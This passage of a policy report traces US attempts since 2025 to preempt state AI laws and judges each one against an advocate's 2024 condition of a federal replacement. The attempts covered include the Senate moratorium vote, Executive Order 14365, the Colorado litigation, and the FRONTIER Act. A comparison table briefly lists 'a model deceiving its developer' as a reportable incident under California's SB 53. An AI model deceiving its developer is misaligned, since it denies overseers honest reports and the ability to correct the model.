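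They also advised states to write laws that did not single out AI. For example, a state worried about AI discrimination in lending could strengthen its rules for all automated lending decisions. But the moratorium covered automated decision systems as well as AI, so the state's rule would also have had to apply to human loan officers or other comparable methods.

Many supporters of preemption had asked for something narrower. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had suggested pausing state laws about developing frontier models until national standards were in place. Google had asked for preemption together with a national framework. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the moratorium in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium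 as "far too blunt an instrument", though he sympathised with the wish for simpler rules.

### Calvin, Encode and the coalition

Calvin does not appear to have commented publicly on the moratorium while Congress was debating it. In her 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Revanur described Calvin as the lawyer who reviews bills in detail for Encode, but her example concerned child safety bills and free speech. She credited Adam Billen with coordinating the coalition against preemption, including monthly calls for hundreds of allies.

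Billen also spoke publicly for Encode. On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat, led the group, which argued that the moratorium would "cut short democratic discussion of AI policy in the states". *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* names Encode as an organiser of the letter, alongside groups including Common Sense Media and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Billen said in Encode's statement that "by wiping out state AI legislation, Congress would leave millions of Americans vulnerable", and he mentioned deepfake pornography and fraud.

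On 28 June, Encode and three groups concerned with children and young people led more than 140 organisations in a letter to the Senate. The letter warned that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control" (Encode, 2025). Blackburn publicised it the same day. Encode separately objected that the moratorium would push states to rely on private lawsuits to enforce every future AI law. This was a plausible workaround, because the text barred enforcement by states but did not mention enforcement by citizens.

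Encode's campaign shared Calvin's objection to removing state laws without a federal replacement. His main concern was catastrophes, and he had defended SB 1047 as protection against them, but the coalition talked mostly about children, scams and deepfakes. Revanur later explained that people with very different aims are easier to unite against a common enemy than behind a shared proposal.

### The vote of 1 July 2025

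By the end of June, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, predicted in Axios' *Q&A with North Carolina attorney general Jeff Jackson* (2025) that Congress would "abdicate here like they did with the internet, privacy and social media". In 2024, Calvin had made much the same argument about congressional delay.

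Republicans opposed the moratorium for several reasons. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri disliked special treatment for large technology companies, and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida defended child safety rules he had signed. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman, objected to taking power from the states and said she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines". She threatened to oppose the whole budget bill, which the House had passed by one vote, if it came back with the moratorium in it. Even some who favoured a pause disliked tying it to money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. ICLE's *Commerce Committee Should Be Wary of Tying State AI-Law Moratorium to BEAD* quotes one who said that state AI laws "deserve a pause" but that the link to BEAD would set a bad precedent.

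Blackburn abandoned her deal with Cruz less than 24 hours after making it, then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* quotes a floor speech in which Blackburn listed technology bills that Congress had failed to pass and said that the states had acted instead. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 during a 27-hour session of voting on the budget bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted against it. President Trump signed the bill, without the moratorium, on 4 July.

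The moratorium had less opposition than the vote margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision, after telling the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Before the vote, Obsolete estimated that four Republicans would be enough to remove the moratorium if every Democrat voted to do so, and Andrews counts four who had opposed it openly from the start. Once Blackburn changed sides, the moratorium was probably going to lose narrowly, and its remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for it.

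Commentators disagree about what the Senate rejected. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a decade-long federal ban. Alvarez opposes such bans but thinks the moratorium failed because of how its drafters had to write it to fit the budget rules, not because nearly every senator objected to preemption. Her explanation fits the events better, since a shorter moratorium with more exemptions had come close to winning Blackburn's vote.

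Blackburn's reasons also overlap only partly with Calvin's. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy. Like Calvin, she would accept preemption in return for federal protections, but the protections she asked for did not concern frontier models. Cantwell also said after the vote that senators could now work on a national AI framework.

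Supporters of preemption did not give up. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said "we're still gonna work it", according to Inside Privacy. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, regretted the defeat but thought a similar proposal would be "dead on arrival" as a separate bill. Outside the budget process, it would need 60 Senate votes and therefore some Democratic support.

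## How do his objections apply to the attempts made since July 2025?

Efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the Senate's vote in July 2025. Until the spring of 2026, Republican leaders and the White House tried to remove state laws while offering few or no federal rules. Drafts in Congress since June 2026 are harder to judge because they pair preemption with real duties for frontier developers.

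Calvin does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these attempts. The best guide to his view is the condition he set in 2024, that Congress should replace any state laws it overrides with a federal standard. Applying it to later proposals is an inference, and he may have changed his mind since.

| Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rules offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence bill, November 2025 | Preemption of unclear scope | None of substance | Dropped in December 2025 |
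| Executive order, 11 December 2025 | Lawsuits and threats to funding | None | Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled on it |
| White House framework, 20 March 2026 | Preemption of laws that impose "undue burdens" | A "minimally burdensome" standard | Advice to Congress only |
| Great American AI Act, 4 June 2026 | Three-year ban on laws about model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Draft, partly turned into the FRONTIER Act |
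| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | Ban on three kinds of duty for frontier developers | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Introduced, then revised in November |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Override of unknown scope | Duty of care, power to block models | No text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Override of some laws | Outside evaluation, limited power to block models | Anthropic promised to rewrite the override |
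| Three proposals, December 2026 | Stronger state laws survive | A new regulator and model evaluations | None is law |

### The defence bill

On 20 November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which often carries unrelated measures because Congress treats it as must-pass. Four days later, Bullock (2025) noted in *AI Federalism* that the sponsors had still not published their text. That month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

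According to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*, Ted Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, pushed for preemption in the defence bill, seemingly without a meaningful federal substitute. Child safety groups, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders opposed the push. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* also lists state lawmakers, unions and faith leaders among the opponents. Scalise gave up in early December, conceding that the defence bill was not the "best place" for preemption.

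If Transformer's account is right, the measure failed Calvin's condition for the same reason as the moratorium.

### What the executive order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, goes through it section by section. Its main instructions are:

1. The attorney general must create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.
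2. The Commerce Department must review state AI laws and identify the burdensome ones. It must flag any that make models alter truthful outputs, or that require disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.
3. Commerce must make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme. The part at stake is the funding not needed to build networks. Other agencies must look for grants to which they can attach similar conditions.
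4. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to state laws that require altered outputs.
5. White House advisers must recommend legislation to preempt state AI laws. They may not propose preempting laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state government's own purchases of AI.

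The exceptions in the last instruction apply only to the legislation the advisers recommend. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from listing one as burdensome.

The order cannot preempt anything itself because it has no statute behind it. Each instruction depends on action by a court, an agency or Congress, and the agencies may lack the power to act. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this case in Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. The FCC's authority covers communications providers, not AI developers. Butler also pointed out that Cruz had tried to pass a statute to impose much the same broadband condition, which reasonably suggests, but does not prove, that Commerce could not impose it alone.

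The agencies were also slow. The order set a deadline of 11 March 2026 for most of this work, which only the Justice Department met, creating the task force on 9 January. Jung (2026) reports in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that by late June, Commerce had published neither its list nor its notice on broadband money. The FCC could not begin until Commerce had finished.

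In the statement it proposed on 1 July, the FTC described a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the Act. EPIC replied to the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law.

### The order in court

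Before any of these cases, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote in *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* that Justice Department challenges to state laws looked unlikely to succeed. It still advised companies to watch the challenges, because they might affect how states enforced their laws.

That is close to what happened in Colorado. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's law on automated decisions. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. In its own complaint, it alleged that the law violated equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's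 *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. On 14 May, Governor Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

Jung counts the case as the task force's first win. The department got rid of the law, but no court decided whether it was constitutional, and Polis had been asking for changes since before the order. The equal protection argument also has no obvious use against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

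The department has had less success in Minnesota. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department backed xAI's challenge to a ban on AI tools that generate realistic nude images from ordinary pictures. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction on 4 September. The main reasons were that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, so this ruling did not settle the constitutional question either. xAI has appealed.

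Another xAI lawsuit may matter more for laws on frontier AI. It challenges AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data, and it had reached a federal appeals court by spring 2026. A ruling that AB 2013 unconstitutionally compels speech would also put at risk SB 53's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks.

Encode's Adam Billen predicted in LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* that even if courts overturned the whole order, its "chilling effect" on states would be "huge", because they would fear an attack by the administration. Colorado's retreat fits that prediction, but New York and Illinois both completed their frontier AI laws after the order.

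The order sets no federal safety rules, so it does not meet Calvin's condition. The next president can also withdraw it, which is the weakness Calvin saw in President Biden's order.

### The March framework

On 20 March 2026, the White House published the recommendations called for in the order. It called on Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

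The framework has no legal force, but it returned the dispute to Congress, where Jung, who favours federal preemption, thinks it belongs. Calvin would probably agree that Congress should decide. Whether he could accept the result would depend on what the national standard required, and a standard whose main feature is a low burden may require little.

### The Great American AI Act and SB 53

Jay Obernolte, the moratorium's champion in the House, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill and persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. On 4 June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

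The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and safety testing. States could still have enforced general laws and laws on how people offer and use AI systems.

In return, the draft would have created federal duties for frontier developers, many of them copied from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws.

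| | California SB 53 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | The same, but only with revenue above $50 million |
| Quality of published documents | Company decides | Commerce can set minimum standards |
| Independent audit | None | Every six months for large developers, by a licensed auditor |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | The same |
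| Incidents covered | Some only if they cause harm; includes a model deceiving its developer | No harm needed; leaves out deception |
| Protected whistleblowing | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law | Breaches of federal law only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |

The federal duties are stronger overall, mainly because of the audits and the power to set minimum standards. The whistleblower protection, however, is weaker. The draft would not have protected an employee who warned the government about a dangerous but legal project, and whistleblower protection is one of the measures Calvin favours.

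### Is the bargain worth taking?

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but concludes that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

He objects to how far the preemption clause reaches. He would consider it "a very reasonable compromise" to replace only the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws with federal versions. But no earlier preemption statute uses the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", and he expects courts to look at what a state law does rather than how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from regulating. Courts could likewise strike down a state law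 that applies to companies offering chatbots if a company could comply only by retraining the model.

On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have blocked a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's law on training data, and Colorado's replacement law. It might also have blocked several states' laws on children and chatbots. The draft had no child safety rules to put in their place.

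Bullock worries even more about laws that states have not yet written. He expects AI's risks to become harder to deny, and states to respond between 2027 and 2029 with laws that would have been politically impossible in 2026. Since states have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, the draft might lock in a 2026 framework "indefinitely". Three years is a long time in AI, but "indefinitely" is too strong for a ban that would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

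Much of the case for accepting the bargain also comes from Bullock. If AI turns out to threaten national security, the federal government will have to respond, and it cannot build the expertise to do so in a few months. The draft would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on AI testing, and let it license auditors and write rules for them. Illinois requires audits but has no such rules, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors, so Bullock predicts that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome. In California, xAI meets SB 53's requirements with a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

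Doing nothing also has drawbacks. On 12 June, eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. Bullock argues that the government had to improvise with doubtful legal powers because Congress had never given it suitable ones. Officials would still have to be willing to use better powers, and he notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little interest in AI safety.

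Other opponents wanted more than Bullock did. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), state legislators objected to any three-year freeze. A joint letter quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it". Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026).

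Calvin's 2024 position is closer to Bullock's than to the joint letter's, because he did not ask for a floor. He could accept losing the frontier laws in exchange for this draft, perhaps with better whistleblower protection. But he would have reason to reject losing the Texas and Colorado laws, which the draft would have removed without a federal substitute. This is an inference, but it follows fairly directly from what he said.

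### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan fixed much of this within seven weeks. On 23 July, they introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It bars "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. The bill spares laws protecting minors and rules on how people deploy and use AI.

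The federal duties became tougher. Developers would have 72 hours to report most incidents, and basic duties would no longer have a revenue threshold. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the company used it only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the possibility of renewal.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, identifies two remaining gaps in the July bill. The bill dropped the whistleblower section. It also did not tie preemption to the federal duties, so if a court struck down those duties, states might still be unable to enforce their own. The first gap is less serious than it looks, because whistleblowing is not among the three areas and California could argue that its protections survive. The second could leave neither state nor federal rules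 in force, which is the outcome Calvin objected to. Otherwise, the bill comes closer to meeting his 2024 condition than any earlier attempt. It replaces the main parts of the frontier laws with federal duties that are mostly stricter, and leaves most other state laws alone.

### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

In September, Reuters reported that Senate majority leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill of their own. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

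A duty of care goes beyond SB 53 and resembles SB 1047, which Calvin defended. But the senators had not published a text by mid-September, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws would be preempted. An override limited to catastrophic risk might satisfy Calvin, but Bullock's objection to the June draft would apply more strongly to one that covered all AI laws.

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that safety advocates thought the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision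 was "not precise enough" and promised to change it.

Calvin's 2024 remarks set no minimum strength for a federal standard, so taken literally, they would let him accept this one. But he later objected to letting OpenAI satisfy SB 53 through weaker voluntary commitments, which suggests that he would first compare the standard's duties with those in state laws.

### The proposals of December 2026

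By early December, the leading proposals in Congress no longer included provisions to override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act still sets no binding safety standards for models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harms. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

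Trahan changed her approach to preemption on 19 November, after elections that gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027. Her revised summary calls for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. As Broadband Breakfast points out, someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. That is easy for a reporting deadline but harder for a law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another.

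None of the three proposals would leave a state with weaker protection than it has now, so Calvin's objection to preemption does not apply to them. They also would not create the uniform national standard he praised in 2024, because states could keep adding stricter rules.
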